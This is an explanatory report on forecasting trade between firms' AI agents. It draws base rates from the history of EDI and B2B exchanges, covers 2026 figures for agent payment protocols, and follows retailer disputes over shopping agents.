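# Forecasting open commerce between AI agents: base rates from EDI and B2B exchanges

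## How firms trade by computer, and what a base rate is

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agent commerce is trade in which such an agent chooses, negotiates or pays on behalf of a person or firm. It is unclear when agents will trade at scale on behalf of strangers, meaning firms with no earlier contract or dealings with each other.

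Since the 1970s, firms have used electronic data interchange (EDI), in which their computers exchange business documents such as orders and invoices in an agreed format. They have used it mostly with partners they already knew. Around 2000, many B2B exchanges opened. These were online marketplaces where many firms could buy from and sell to each other, and they were meant to connect firms that didn't know each other. Most closed within a few years. A forecaster can use both histories to estimate how soon AI agents will trade and in what form, and regulators can use the estimate to decide what to prepare for.

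### The path of one order

X12, the body that maintains the main American EDI standard, publishes sample messages. In a short one titled *Basic Purchase Order*, an invented buyer, ABC Aerospace Corporation, orders 48 units of a single part at $3 each from XYZ Aircraft Parts on 6 May 2000.

The order starts as a record in ABC's purchasing system, where the part number, quantity and price sit in whatever fields ABC's software happens to use. XYZ's software probably arranges them differently. Translation software therefore copies each field into its place in a standard message, here the X12 purchase order, which has the number 850. The line for the goods comes out like this:

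`PO1*1*48*EA*3*PE*MG*R5656-2~`

Asterisks separate the items and a tilde ends the line. XYZ's computer identifies 48 as the quantity by its position as the second item after the tag PO1. Other lines give ABC's company number, rule out substitute parts and state the total of $144. The last line gives the number of lines in the message, ten, so that the receiving computer can detect a missing one. Outside North America a buyer would more often use EDIFACT, the United Nations' family of standards, which has the same basic structure but different codes.

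The software then groups the order with similar messages and puts the group in an electronic envelope that names the sender and the receiver. *An Analysis of ANSI ASC X12 and UN/EDIFACT Electronic Data Interchange* (Aronoff and Hsing, 1995) compares the group to a paper-clipped pile of forms and the envelope to a postal envelope.

ABC could send the envelope straight to XYZ's computer over a telephone line or, today, the internet. In the early 1990s, most firms instead paid a value-added network (VAN), an intermediary that carries EDI messages between firms. The market-research firm INPUT explained why in *The U.S. Electronic Data Interchange Market, 1992-1997* (1992). Two firms' computers often used incompatible communication methods and ran on different schedules, and a direct link needed expensive equipment that worked around the clock. Once a firm had about twenty electronic partners,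 keeping track of each one's requirements became a job in itself. A VAN solved much of this by holding ABC's envelope in a mailbox until XYZ's computer next connected and collected it. INPUT found that 67% of EDI users reached their partners through VANs, while about 8% relied on ordinary telephone lines alone.

When the order arrives, XYZ's computer can send back two different replies. The functional acknowledgment, number 997, confirms that the messages arrived and that their format is valid. In X12's *Basic Functional Acknowledgment*, a single 997 covers three orders and reports three received and three accepted. "Accepted" refers only to format because, as Aronoff and Hsing explained, a 997 reports on the syntax of a group of messages. It doesn't show whether XYZ has the parts and will sell them at $3. To agree to an order or propose changes, a supplier sends the other reply, the purchase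 order acknowledgment, number 855. ABC's order includes a code indicating that it doesn't need an 855.

XYZ next packs the goods and sends a ship notice, number 856, listing what is in each carton or pallet. According to X12's *Supply Chain*, a buyer will want to check most or all of a new supplier's containers against these notices. After a run of matching shipments, the buyer can put the goods straight into the warehouse.

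The supplier then sends an invoice. In X12's *Basic Invoice*, the supplier bills ABC on 13 May for $144.00, due in 30 days, and quotes the original order number, 508517. ABC's system finds the open order with that number, compares its lines with the invoice's and schedules the payment. ABC uses a final message, number 820, to instruct its bank to pay, to tell the supplier which invoice the money is for, or both.

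People take almost no part in EDI. As defined in the US government's standard, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 161-2, Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)* (1996), computers alone usually process the messages, and people step in for errors, quality checks and special situations.

EDI can automate the paperwork between two firms because people have already formed the relationship. X12 notes that buyer and seller typically hold several conversations about the products before any order goes out. A sample acceptance in X12's *Basic Purchase Order Acknowledgment* cites the number of an existing contract. *ORDERS Purchase order message*, a guide to the EDIFACT message from GS1, the organisation that also issues product barcodes, defines an order as one for goods or services "under conditions agreed between the seller and the buyer". Many firms also sign a trading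 partner agreement, a contract that settles how their electronic messages are sent, what they mean and whom they bind.

### Where EDI came from

The idea came out of transport. X12's *Awards* page traces it to the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, when Colonel Edward Guilbert of the US Air Force wanted details of each cargo sent ahead of the aircraft in a standard form. In the 1960s, at the chemical company DuPont, Guilbert developed a set of electronic messages for sending cargo information to a trucking firm. By 1968 so many railroads, airlines, truckers and shipping lines were using electronic manifests that they formed the Transportation Data Coordinating Committee to agree on common standards. Until then, pairs of companies had often used private formats that defined the same item in conflicting ways. The committee published its first standards in July 1975, with 45 message types built from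 189 data elements. It was followed by X12, a committee for trade in general. The US Department of Defense dates X12's charter from the American National Standards Institute to 1979, although X12 gives 1977 for the institute's accreditation of the standards.

The aim of EDI was always to eliminate retyping. INPUT cited a General Electric study that found 70% of the data people entered into computers had come out of other computers. EDI was not intended to help firms find new trading partners, which matters when using its history to forecast trade between strangers.

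### What exchanges added, and what agents add

An EDI user could ask for a price by computer, but only from a supplier it had already identified. In X12's *Basic Request For Quotation*, the buyer, ABC, sends its request to one named supplier and expects delivery by established methods. B2B exchanges were meant to give buyers a wider choice of suppliers. In October 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described them as marketplaces that use the internet to connect businesses, mainly for buying and selling. An exchange listed many vendors' products in one place so that buyers could compare them, and some exchanges auctioned surplus stock. The business magazine *CFO* gave the example of Ratner Steel, a small company that could use such a marketplace to find suppliers and buyers it would not otherwise have met. Sellers could reach customers outside their own region, and visible prices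 put pressure on costs.

After finding a supplier, a buyer still has to read the supplier's terms, bargain over them and decide whether to buy. EDI could not help with this work because its messages come from a fixed list and each has a fixed form. In 1992 INPUT excluded electronic mail from its definition of EDI because it considered freely written text "not machine processable". Language models can process such text, so an agent can read a contract in ordinary prose, ask about an ambiguous clause, make a counter-offer and place the order.

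An AI agent can also handle the exceptions that EDI leaves to people. IBM's *What is electronic data interchange (EDI)?* imagines a future in which an agent notices a damaged shipment, decides whether a replacement is needed, finds the best source for it and sends it. The example fairly illustrates what an agent might do, but IBM sells EDI software and is describing the future, so it isn't evidence that firms let agents do this.

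Agents might also make new connections cheaper. IBM's *Electronic data interchange (EDI) implementation* describes mapping, the work of matching a firm's own data fields to each partner's requirements, as typically the slowest part of setting up EDI. If two agents can resolve these differences themselves, much of that work should disappear. But their ability to read and bargain doesn't show that an unknown supplier will ship what it promised, so a buyer who opens every carton from a new supplier has the same reason to do so when an agent placed the order.

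### Three forms of trade

Whether two firms can rely on each other depends largely on whose rules they trade under, and it helps to separate three arrangements.

In **hub-led trade**, one large firm or platform sets the terms and admits other firms to trade under them. IBM gives the example of a car-parts maker that wants to sell to Walmart. Walmart requires EDI, so the parts maker has to adopt it and keep strictly to Walmart's specifications. The two firms need not have dealt with each other before, but the supplier knows whose rules apply and what it loses by breaking them.

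**Scheme-based trade** takes place between strangers who are both bound by the rules of a common network. A traveller who pays by card in a foreign restaurant has signed nothing with the restaurant. The traveller has an agreement with one bank, the restaurant has one with another bank or payment company, and the card network's rules connect them. Firms buy this way too. In X12's *Credit Card Invoice*, a bank bills ABC for its card purchases. Like a hub, a card network writes rules and controls entry. But a hub is usually the buyer or the owner of the shop, while a card network has no stake in what the traveller eats or what the meal costs.

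**Trade without a scheme** takes place between strangers who share neither a contract nor a network's rules. An example is buying a second-hand bicycle for cash after seeing a notice in a shop window. The general law of sale still applies, but in practice the buyer relies on inspecting the bicycle and the seller on being paid on the spot. Firms that trade at a distance can seldom inspect the goods or collect payment on the spot.

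AI agents could take part in any of the three forms. A supermarket's agent might reorder from approved suppliers, two strangers' agents might deal under the rules of a payment network, or an agent might find an unknown firm on the open web and negotiate a deal with it. A forecast that "agents will trade with each other" could come true through supermarket reordering alone, even if strangers still dealt with one another as they do now. Each form also has its own precedents, so a forecaster has to estimate each one separately.

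### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class.

A firm plans to replace its ordering software, and the project manager expects to finish within six months. Of 40 similar projects at other firms, 10 finished within six months, so the base rate is 25%. The manager objects that this project is different because the new software comes with a ready-made connector to the firm's accounts system. Of the 10 projects that finished on time, 6 had such a connector (60%), compared with 6 of the 30 that ran late (20%). The connector was three times as common among the projects that finished on time, which is evidence in the manager's favour. Forecasters often do this calculation with odds. The odds of finishing on time start at 1 to 3, and multiplying them by three gives 1 to 1, a probability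 of 50%. Counting directly gives the same result, since 6 of the 12 projects with a connector finished on time.

The manager's argument was sound and doubled the estimate, but the project still had an even chance of being late. That would have been hard to guess from the merits of the connector alone, which is the main reason to begin with the base rate. The people closest to a project know its advantages in detail, but they seldom know how many earlier projects had similar advantages and ran late anyway. A forecaster who starts from the record also has to say how much to adjust for each special feature, and why.

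Choosing a reference class takes judgement. Suppose that only 5 of the 40 projects were at firms of the same size and in the same trade as the manager's, and that 3 of those 5 finished on time. The base rate in this narrower class is 60%. These projects resemble the manager's more closely, but there are so few that a different result in one would have changed the base rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in the full set of 40. A careful forecaster looks at several classes and treats a wide spread between their base rates as a sign that the answer is uncertain.

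Base rates for how long a standard takes to develop work the same way. American transport firms took seven years to get from a standards committee in 1968 to published standards in 1975. One case is too few to generalise from, but a collection of such intervals would give a forecaster a range of plausible dates for a new standard.

Applying these base rates to AI agents assumes that the past cases are comparable, and a critic could argue that they are not. EDI linked programs that could handle only messages their makers had foreseen, and exchanges left the reading and bargaining to people. If those limits kept strangers from trading by computer, and agents have removed them, a forecast based on the old record will underestimate how quickly agent commerce will grow. The objection has force, but exchanges also offered something that EDI had lacked, and most of them still closed. It also depends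 on what held the earlier systems back. Agents can plausibly solve problems of formats and labour, but a supplier's reluctance to show its prices to rivals, or a buyer's doubt that a stranger will deliver, could persist however much software improves. A forecast of agent commerce should therefore depart from the base rates only as far as the evidence on why earlier systems succeeded or failed allows.

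## Writing the forecast question and measuring where agent commerce stands

Two people who disagree about a forecast beforehand should be able to agree afterwards on who was right. "AI agents will trade at scale between firms that don't know each other" is too vague for that. An enthusiast might accept a pilot with a hundred purchases, while a sceptic might dismiss billions of dollars' worth. A version that someone could score fixes the size of the trade, the parties and the agent's role:

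> In calendar year Y, did US firms sell other firms goods or services worth at least 1% of US B2B e-commerce, where buyer and seller were strangers and the buyer's AI agent made the purchase without human approval, and did someone insure or guarantee the losses at a published price?

Trade that meets all these conditions is viable. A forecaster should ask the question separately for hub-led trade, scheme-based trade and trade without a scheme, and each has to reach 1% by itself. Some purchases fall under two sets of rules. When a firm buys on Amazon with a Visa card, the purchase counts as hub-led because Amazon decides who may sell and on what terms, while the card network's rules cover only the payment.

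### Strangers, agents and losses

Two firms are no longer strangers after their first order, so the forecast question needs a rule for later orders. A workable compromise is to count whatever the two firms trade in the twelve months after the agent's first purchase, unless people negotiate a contract in the meantime. Counting only first orders would keep the total small however well agents performed, because so much of what firms buy is repeat business. Counting every later order would eventually let almost any supplier qualify, since almost every supplier was once unknown. Firms under common ownership are never strangers. Opening an account to make the purchase doesn't count as an earlier contract, because otherwise no agent purchase through a large platform could qualify.

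An agent should count only if it picks the seller or agrees on the price and terms, and then places the order without a person's approval. Payment alone is not enough, since EDI software already schedules payments without supervision. A person may set a spending limit in advance.

The seller may use an agent or an ordinary web shop, because outsiders can seldom tell what software a seller runs and the buying firm takes much the same risk either way. Requiring agents on both sides would be closer to the popular picture of machines bargaining with each other, but it would make the event less likely, so a forecaster who wants that stricter rule should expect a later date.

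The last condition requires an insurer, bank, payment network or marketplace to publish a price for covering non-delivery, non-payment and orders the agent had no authority to place. The price matters because a company may offer free cover as a promotion and drop it once claims arrive. If a seller insures itself against non-payment by strangers, this still counts as trade without a scheme because the buyers have accepted no common rules.

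### One per cent of what

The Census Bureau (2021) put the electronic sales of US merchant wholesalers at $2,873.1 billion in 2019, a third of their total sales. Manufacturers' electronic shipments were $3,887.6 billion, or 67.8% of their total shipments. The two add up to $6.76 trillion, and 1% of that is about $68 billion.

The Census Bureau's *2023 AIES E-Commerce Question* defines a sale as e-commerce if the buyer places the order, or the two sides negotiate price and terms, over the internet, by email or through an EDI network, even if payment happens offline. An order that a purchasing clerk types into an email therefore counts the same as one that passes between two computers.

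Adding the two sectors together overstates how much firms buy from each other. The Census Bureau's *About "E-Stats"* warned that its sector figures "are not additive", because manufacturers report shipments and wholesalers report sales. The sum counts goods twice when a factory sells them to a wholesaler and the wholesaler sells them to a shop. It also includes manufacturers' shipments to other plants of their own company. But an official body publishes the sum regularly, and a scorer needs that more than a perfect measure.

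A private estimate, from Digital Commerce 360's *B2B Ecommerce Market Forecast Report*, puts US B2B e-commerce much lower, at $2.93 trillion in 2025, which would reduce the threshold to $29 billion. The same publisher estimates that more than 90% of B2B transactions are now electronic, yet its e-commerce figure is only about a fifth of the $15.12 trillion that manufacturers and distributors sold. The figure therefore probably leaves out much of EDI, so the official series is the better choice for a question about EDI's successors.

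The 2019 figures are old, and the Census Bureau has since moved this work into a single Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES). The table to cite is AIES00ECOM in the Bureau's *2023 AIES Data Tables*, which also has a 2024 version. A scorer should add the manufacturing and wholesale lines for the year in question. For a rough update, the sales totals from Digital Commerce 360 (2026) imply that manufacturing and wholesale sales grew by about 30% between 2019 and 2025. If the electronic share stayed the same, the threshold is now near $88 billion, and if the share rose, the threshold is higher, so the $68 billion is best treated as a minimum.

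Scoring will also be slow. The Census Bureau (2026) released the full 2024 survey on 3 September 2026, twenty months after the year ended. On that schedule, nobody could score a forecast for 2030 until about September 2032.

The official numbers are not especially firm either. According to the Census Bureau's *E-Stats Methodology*, the weighted response rate for wholesalers' e-commerce was only 40.4% in 2022, and the Bureau filled the gaps with estimates based on similar firms that did answer. Hsieh (2024), in *E-Commerce Exploratory Interviews for AIES*, reported on interviews the Bureau commissioned about misreported and under-reported online revenue. Even a 20% error in the total would move the threshold by only about $14 billion. But an error that size would hide agent commerce equal to 1% of the total, so someone has to count agents' purchases directly instead of looking for a rise in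 total e-commerce.

### Who could count agents' purchases

The Census Bureau is an obvious candidate for measuring agent commerce. Its current question doesn't separate orders by people from orders by agents, but the Bureau has a precedent for adding a line. Its wholesale survey asked firms for their total sales, e-commerce sales and the part of e-commerce sales that came through EDI. But the Bureau asks sellers, who often can't tell whether an agent placed an order, let alone whether a person approved it first.

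A card network can mark the payments that agents start and check whether a card has paid the same seller before. It can't see a contract between the buyer and seller, or purchases they settle by bank transfer weeks later, as with the 30-day invoice in X12's sample messages. Public blockchains record every payment made on them, but not which firm, if any, owns the account that paid.

The best source would be a survey of buyers, since they know what they have delegated, with the payment networks' counts as a check. Until such a survey exists, the question should resolve as "no" by default for any year in which no statistical office, payment network or independent researcher publishes an estimate above the threshold and explains the method. This rule is somewhat biased toward "no", because agents could pass 1% unnoticed. A forecaster should therefore give the event itself a slightly higher probability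 than a "yes" resolution.

### Testing the wording

Many agents pay for requests made through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or a service from another. These payments are one of several cases that resemble the forecast event but may not count as it.

| Case | Between firms? | Strangers? | Agent decides? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer buys shoes inside a chatbot | No | Often | No, the consumer confirms | No |
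| A firm's agent reorders from a contracted supplier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An agent pays a few cents for an API call | Perhaps | Usually | Only if it chose the service | Sometimes |
| An agent finds a new packaging supplier and a manager approves the order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same agent orders by itself, within a $5,000 limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Excluding orders from contracted suppliers has the largest effect, because firms already trust software most with reordering, and these orders could plausibly grow to many billions of dollars. Where a supermarket or another large buyer wrote the contract, such reordering is hub-led trade and descends directly from EDI.

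Whether the API call counts depends on who chose the service. If a programmer wired one weather service into an agent, the agent only pays, so the purchase doesn't count. If the agent compared three unknown services and picked one on behalf of a firm, the purchase counts, although it would take nearly a trillion purchases at seven cents each to reach $68 billion.

The packaging example shows how much the test depends on whether a person approves the order. If a manager approves a hundred orders a day without reading them, all hundred fail the test, even though the manager has little control over them. Excluding such orders is acceptable because a rule based on how carefully people approve orders would be impossible to score.

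### Payments between machines

Paid API calls are the best-measured trade between software run by strangers. Many use x402, a protocol that the crypto company Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now looks after. It revives 402, a reply code that the web's engineers set aside in 1997 to mean "payment required". Card fees made tiny payments uneconomic, and the code went unused. An agent asks a server for, say, a delivery quote, and the server replies with the price and an address to pay. The agent sends the money in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar, and receives the quote.

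In *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* (2026), Visa and the data firm Artemis totaled these payments after removing the tests and "wash" trades (people paying themselves to make a service look busy) that they could identify. They did the same for the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a newer rival from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. Two other counts show how traffic has changed. Grant's *Agentic Commerce Traffic on Coinbase’s Protocol Has Yet to Accelerate* (2026) relays daily figures for February 2026 from the news site CoinDesk, and Merit's *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) covers June. Merit runs tracking sites for both protocols and has an interest in their growth.

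| Protocol and period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402, May 2025 to 21 April 2026 (Visa) | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| x402, February 2026 (Grant) | 131,000 a day | $28,000 a day | 21 cents |
| x402, 30 days to 1 July 2026 (Merit) | 450,000 a day | about $32,000 a day | 7 cents |
| MPP, mid-March to 21 April 2026 (Visa) | 115,000 in all | $25,000 in all | 22 cents |
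| MPP, 30 days to 1 July 2026 (Merit) | 503,632 in all | about $55,000 in all | 11 cents |

The values for the 30 days to July are based on Merit's average payment, which may not apply to that month. If it does, the number of x402 payments more than tripled between February and June while their total value hardly grew. Merit called MPP's growth "a takeoff", and payments there multiplied, but they started at a few hundred dollars a day.

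Use of x402 hasn't grown steadily either. Visa's total averages more than 300,000 payments a day over the whole period, over twice the February level, so traffic seems to have fallen and then recovered. Differences in counting may explain part of the swing.

Test traffic makes all these numbers harder to interpret. According to Grant, activity on February's busiest day appeared to consist entirely of tests and trial runs. Merit doesn't say whether it removes tests. By 1 July, Merit had counted 185.9 million x402 payments since launch, 76 million more than Visa had counted ten weeks earlier. New payments at the pace Merit reported for June would account for about 32 million of the difference. Much of the remaining 44 million may be traffic that Visa filtered out.

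Visa also described the average payment on both protocols as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals imply a higher average. Most payments are probably that small, with a few larger ones pulling the average up. Merit reports the same pattern for June, with almost all payments below a cent and averages of seven and eleven cents.

Even at February's rate of $28,000 a day, payments would total about $10 million a year. The $15.0 million that Visa counted over nearly a year would have to grow about 4,500-fold to reach $68 billion, which is a little more than twelve doublings. Much of that $15.0 million wouldn't count, because some of the payers are hobbyists rather than firms, and many agents pay for services that a programmer chose.

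Payments in stablecoins over x402 are nonetheless the clearest existing example of trade without a scheme. Anyone can offer a service, and anyone with the tokens can pay for it. The protocol specifies how to pay, but nobody has to refund a bad purchase. When a purchase costs seven cents, a buyer can stop using a poor seller, but that would be little remedy for a missing truckload of steel. MPP is harder to classify because it accepts both stablecoins and cards. Its card payments are scheme-based, since the card network's rules apply to them.

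The condition about losses looks as far from being met as the one about size. Visa noted that when an agent buys the wrong thing, it isn't clear whether the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be held responsible. There is also no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

### Purchases of ordinary goods

Companies have announced many AI shopping services but sold little through them. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, and by March 2026 it was closing the service. Forrester, a market-research firm, found that US consumers' use of it stayed low throughout. Walmart's shoppers bought items inside the chat at about a third of the rate for items that required clicking through to Walmart's own site. ChatGPT has since gone back mainly to helping people find products, and most merchants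 with apps there send customers to their own checkouts. Instant Checkout was hub-led, since merchants sold on OpenAI's platform and terms. It would not have met the forecast question's criteria in any case, because its buyers were consumers who confirmed their own purchases.

Other companies kept launching products. In January 2026 Microsoft and Stripe announced a checkout inside the Copilot assistant. Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for buying through AI services, with Walmart, Target, Etsy, Wayfair and Shopify. Forrester lists both launches but gives no sales figures. The card networks, whose purchases are scheme-based, were still running trials. Visa had completed "hundreds" of agent purchases by December 2025. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander made what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, in a controlled setting. Stripe,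 which sells tools for agent commerce, conceded in its annual letter that parts of the industry had overhyped it too early.

The largest count comes from China, where Alipay's payment service for AI agents had handled 120 million transactions by February 2026, more than x402 handled in its first eleven months. Most were orders, mainly for food and drink, that consumers placed with the online shop Taobao through Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen. Alibaba and its affiliates run the chatbot, the shop and the payment service, so this is an unusually pure case of hub-led trade. It suggests that high volume comes soonest where one group controls every step, though it is a single case and the buyers were consumers rather than businesses.

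The forecast depends on purchases between firms, where evidence is thinnest. Forrester expects payments between agents to take off there first, because firms' payments are repetitive and firms are already automating the work around them. That may be right, but repetitive payments mostly go to suppliers a firm already knows. In *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, Sadanani describes early examples from Stripe's business. Some sellers charge agents for each request for a price, a stock level or a delivery quote, and others charge for each completed task, such as replenishing stock. Sadanani says this isn't yet common in traditional retail. Neither Forrester nor Sadanani gives the number or value of purchases between firms, so the starting point is unknown, but none of the published volumes suggests that it is more than a tiny fraction of 1%.

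Agent commerce still requires work to match data formats. According to Sadanani, some brands have had to reformat the same product catalogue six different ways to appear in several AI services. Stripe sells a remedy for this, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

Sadanani reports fraud rates near zero among the large retailers that use Stripe's tools for agents. This is encouraging, but Stripe already knew most of the shoppers from earlier purchases elsewhere, and two firms meeting for the first time may have no such history.

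### Who lets agents in

Large retailers are setting their own conditions for agents. *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart's Agent Profiles, planned for November 2026, will require customers either to cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200 or to approve every order. If a firm's agent bought under the same rules, only orders placed under a cap could count towards the forecast, because the agent would make those decisions itself.

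Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. It is discussing with Meta how Meta's agent, Muse, should do this. Both retailers' rules are hub-led, and they might also help with measurement. If suppliers to businesses adopted Home Depot's condition, they would know which orders came from agents and could report those orders to the Census Bureau.

Amazon has tried to keep out other companies' agents, mainly that of Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from the site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer-hacking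 laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They reasoned that the user accesses the site, through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

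The court left that ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Muse from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 21 September 2026).

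Rijo's conclusion that retailers now face agents that no statute lets them bar goes further than the August decision, which concerned a temporary order and rested on hacking law. The decision ended a court's ban on one agent but did not require Amazon to serve any. Amazon's block on Muse shows that a retailer can still try to shut agents out by technical means. Even if Perplexity won completely, the trade would remain hub-led, because a user's agent would still buy from Amazon's shop, through the user's account and on Amazon's terms.

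Amazon is more permissive with its own agent, "Buy For Me," which it has been testing since April 2025. The agent uses the customer's card to complete purchases on other merchants' websites, and Forrester notes that merchants objected.

A shared standard could spare agents from learning each shop's rules. In October 2026, Meta and the AI company Sierra were developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart were working with them. The standard is for personal agents, although firms' agents might later use the same format. If the companies share only a format and each still decides which agents to admit, trade under it will be hub-led. It would become scheme-based if they also agreed on common rules for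 who may take part and who pays when an order goes wrong.

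## Measuring how EDI spread and who made suppliers adopt it

Large buyers ("hubs") often required their suppliers to use EDI, so hub-led trade has a long electronic record. A forecaster can use that record to estimate how long a new way of trading takes to spread once firms have a common standard, and how much of the spread depends on powerful customers.

### From the first standards to half of manufacturing

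American transport firms published the first EDI standards in 1975. The later milestones came slowly.

| Milestone | Year | Years after 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 US firms use EDI, 0.4% of all businesses | 1992 | 17 |
| 100,000 US firms use EDI, 5% of potential users | about 1997 | 22 |
| EDI carries 7% of merchant wholesalers' sales | 2000 | 25 |
| EDI carries 14% of merchant wholesalers' sales | 2010 | 35 |
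| E-commerce of all kinds passes half of manufacturers' shipments | 2012 | 37 |

Measured from the start of X12 in 1977 or 1979, each lag is two to four years shorter.

The 1992 count is from INPUT, and the 0.4% is that count divided by the seven million US businesses INPUT mentions elsewhere. The next count is Oakie's, which *The Adoption and Impact of EDI in Dutch SME's* (van Heck and Ribbers, 1999) cites along with a total of 1.9 million potential users. The 1992 users were 1.3% of that smaller total. If the two counts are comparable, the number of US users quadrupled in five years, growing 32% a year. The number of Dutch users grew 19% a year, from 15,000 in 1994 to 25,000 about three years later. By then, 6% of the 400,000 Dutch firms that might have used EDI were using it, and van Heck and Ribbers noted that adoption fell short of expectations.

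The figures for 2000 and 2010 measure sales rather than firms. ACHR News' *E-Commerce Report Says Manufacturing Leads the Way* (2002) reports Census Bureau results for 2000, when e-commerce made up 7.7% of wholesalers' sales and 18.4% of manufacturers' shipments. According to Net Solutions' *How much of B2B commerce is digital?*, EDI accounted for 88% of the wholesalers' e-commerce, or nearly 7% of their total sales. In manufacturing, plants that took online orders mainly by EDI made about two-thirds of the shipments ordered online, which suggests that EDI was used for roughly 12% of all shipments.

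Net Solutions, which builds online shops, calls this the last official American split between EDI and the web. In fact the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2010* contains a later one. By 2010 EDI's part of wholesalers' e-commerce had slipped to 70.7%, but e-commerce had grown to 20.2% of their sales, so EDI carried 14%. The web was gaining on EDI while EDI's own share of sales doubled. (These figures leave out the sales branches that manufacturers run, as the 2000 figures did. With the branches included, EDI carried nearly 18%.)

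Manufacturers' e-commerce rose from 49.3% of shipments in 2011 to 51.9% in 2012, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2012 E-Stats*. It had reached 67.8% by 2019 and was 67.6% in the Bureau's 2023 survey, as quoted by Net Solutions. The wholesalers' share rose from 33% to 35.9% over the same period. The $88 billion estimate of the forecast threshold assumed that these shares had stayed the same, so it is probably only a little low. The totals include web and email orders, so EDI alone may never have accounted for half of manufacturers' shipments.

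British figures, also from Net Solutions, suggest that EDI had matured by the 2010s. Sales by EDI grew by only about a quarter between 2009 and 2019, while sales through websites more than tripled. In 2019, sales through each channel were about £334 billion.

The first hub mandates, in which a large buyer (the hub) told suppliers to adopt EDI or lose its business, are harder to date. *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* (Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter, 1995) mentions American carmakers that required their suppliers to use EDI, and threats by carmakers and department-store chains "in recent years". But INPUT had already found in 1991 that 40% of users adopted EDI because customers required or requested it. Such demands were therefore common by 1991, 16 years after the first standards, and must have begun earlier.

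### Firms, relationships and money

EDI was tiny in 1992 by one measure and already important by another. INPUT pointed out that EDI can grow without gaining users. If firm A exchanges messages with B and C, and B and C then connect to each other, the number of users stays at three but the number of trading relationships rises from two to three. A group of *n* users can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relationships, so five users could form 10, and the 25,000 users of 1992 could have formed 312 million.

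EDI users formed only a small fraction of the relationships possible between them, because EDI grew in clusters that INPUT called "hub and spoke", with a large firm at the centre and its suppliers around it. A supplier that adopted EDI gained a link to that firm but seldom to anyone else. A hub and its 100 suppliers form only 100 of the 5,050 relationships possible among them. In INPUT's survey, firms that had outgrown and replaced their first EDI software averaged 168 electronic partners. Even if all 25,000 users had had that many, they would have formed only 2.1 million relationships, less than 1% of those possible.

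INPUT found that a typical EDI user got 80% of its business from 20% of its partners and connected those partners first. A buyer with 100 suppliers could therefore cover about 80% of its purchases by connecting 20 of them. INPUT thought the whole economy might follow the same rule, with EDI never spreading beyond the fifth of firms that produced most of the output.

In Europe, too, EDI accounts for a larger share of turnover than of firms. According to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024), 5.8% of EU enterprises made "EDI-type" sales, in which orders arrive as structured messages, in 2022. The proportion was 5.6% in 2024, according to newer Eurostat figures in Cross-Border Magazine's *Marketplace Usage Across the EU*. Yet EDI-type sales brought in 11% of enterprises' turnover, according to Net Solutions. Sales through websites and apps, which about a fifth of enterprises used, brought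 in 8%.

Being connected doesn't mean that a firm sends everything electronically. O'Callaghan and Turner (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange Concepts and Issues*, use the term "intensity" for the proportion of one type of document, such as orders, that passes through EDI. INPUT's 1992 survey of 134 EDI users shows how much intensity varied:

| Share of orders sent or received by EDI | Share of the firms |
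|---|---|
| 80–100% | 20% |
| 6–80% | 44% |
| 1–5% | 18% |
| None | 16% |

About a third of the EDI users INPUT surveyed handled few or no orders by EDI. The survey probably overstates EDI's importance, since INPUT spoke to the people who ran EDI programmes, and 47% of the firms had at least 1,000 employees.

INPUT also estimated that more than half of the 25,000 users had never linked EDI to the software that processed their orders. Perhaps as many as 80% printed each incoming order and typed it in again. Counting only firms whose computers exchanged data without retyping, there could have been as few as 5,000 users in 1992.

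In 1992, 0.4% of businesses used EDI, but EDI's share of trade was much higher. The count of 25,000 users also overstated how many firms had automated their ordering. Counts of firms that "use AI agents" will have both problems, so the forecast question measures the value of what agents buy.

### The supplier's decision

A hub gains most from EDI when all its partners use it. As Hart and Saunders (1993), in *Themes of Power and Trust in EDI Relationships*, note, a firm has to keep a second system running until its last partner has switched. Many small suppliers had less to gain, and the hub had to change their calculation. A supplier will adopt EDI if:

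> its own savings + any subsidy + the profit it would lose by refusing > the cost of adopting

All four amounts cover the same period, which is as far ahead as the supplier plans.

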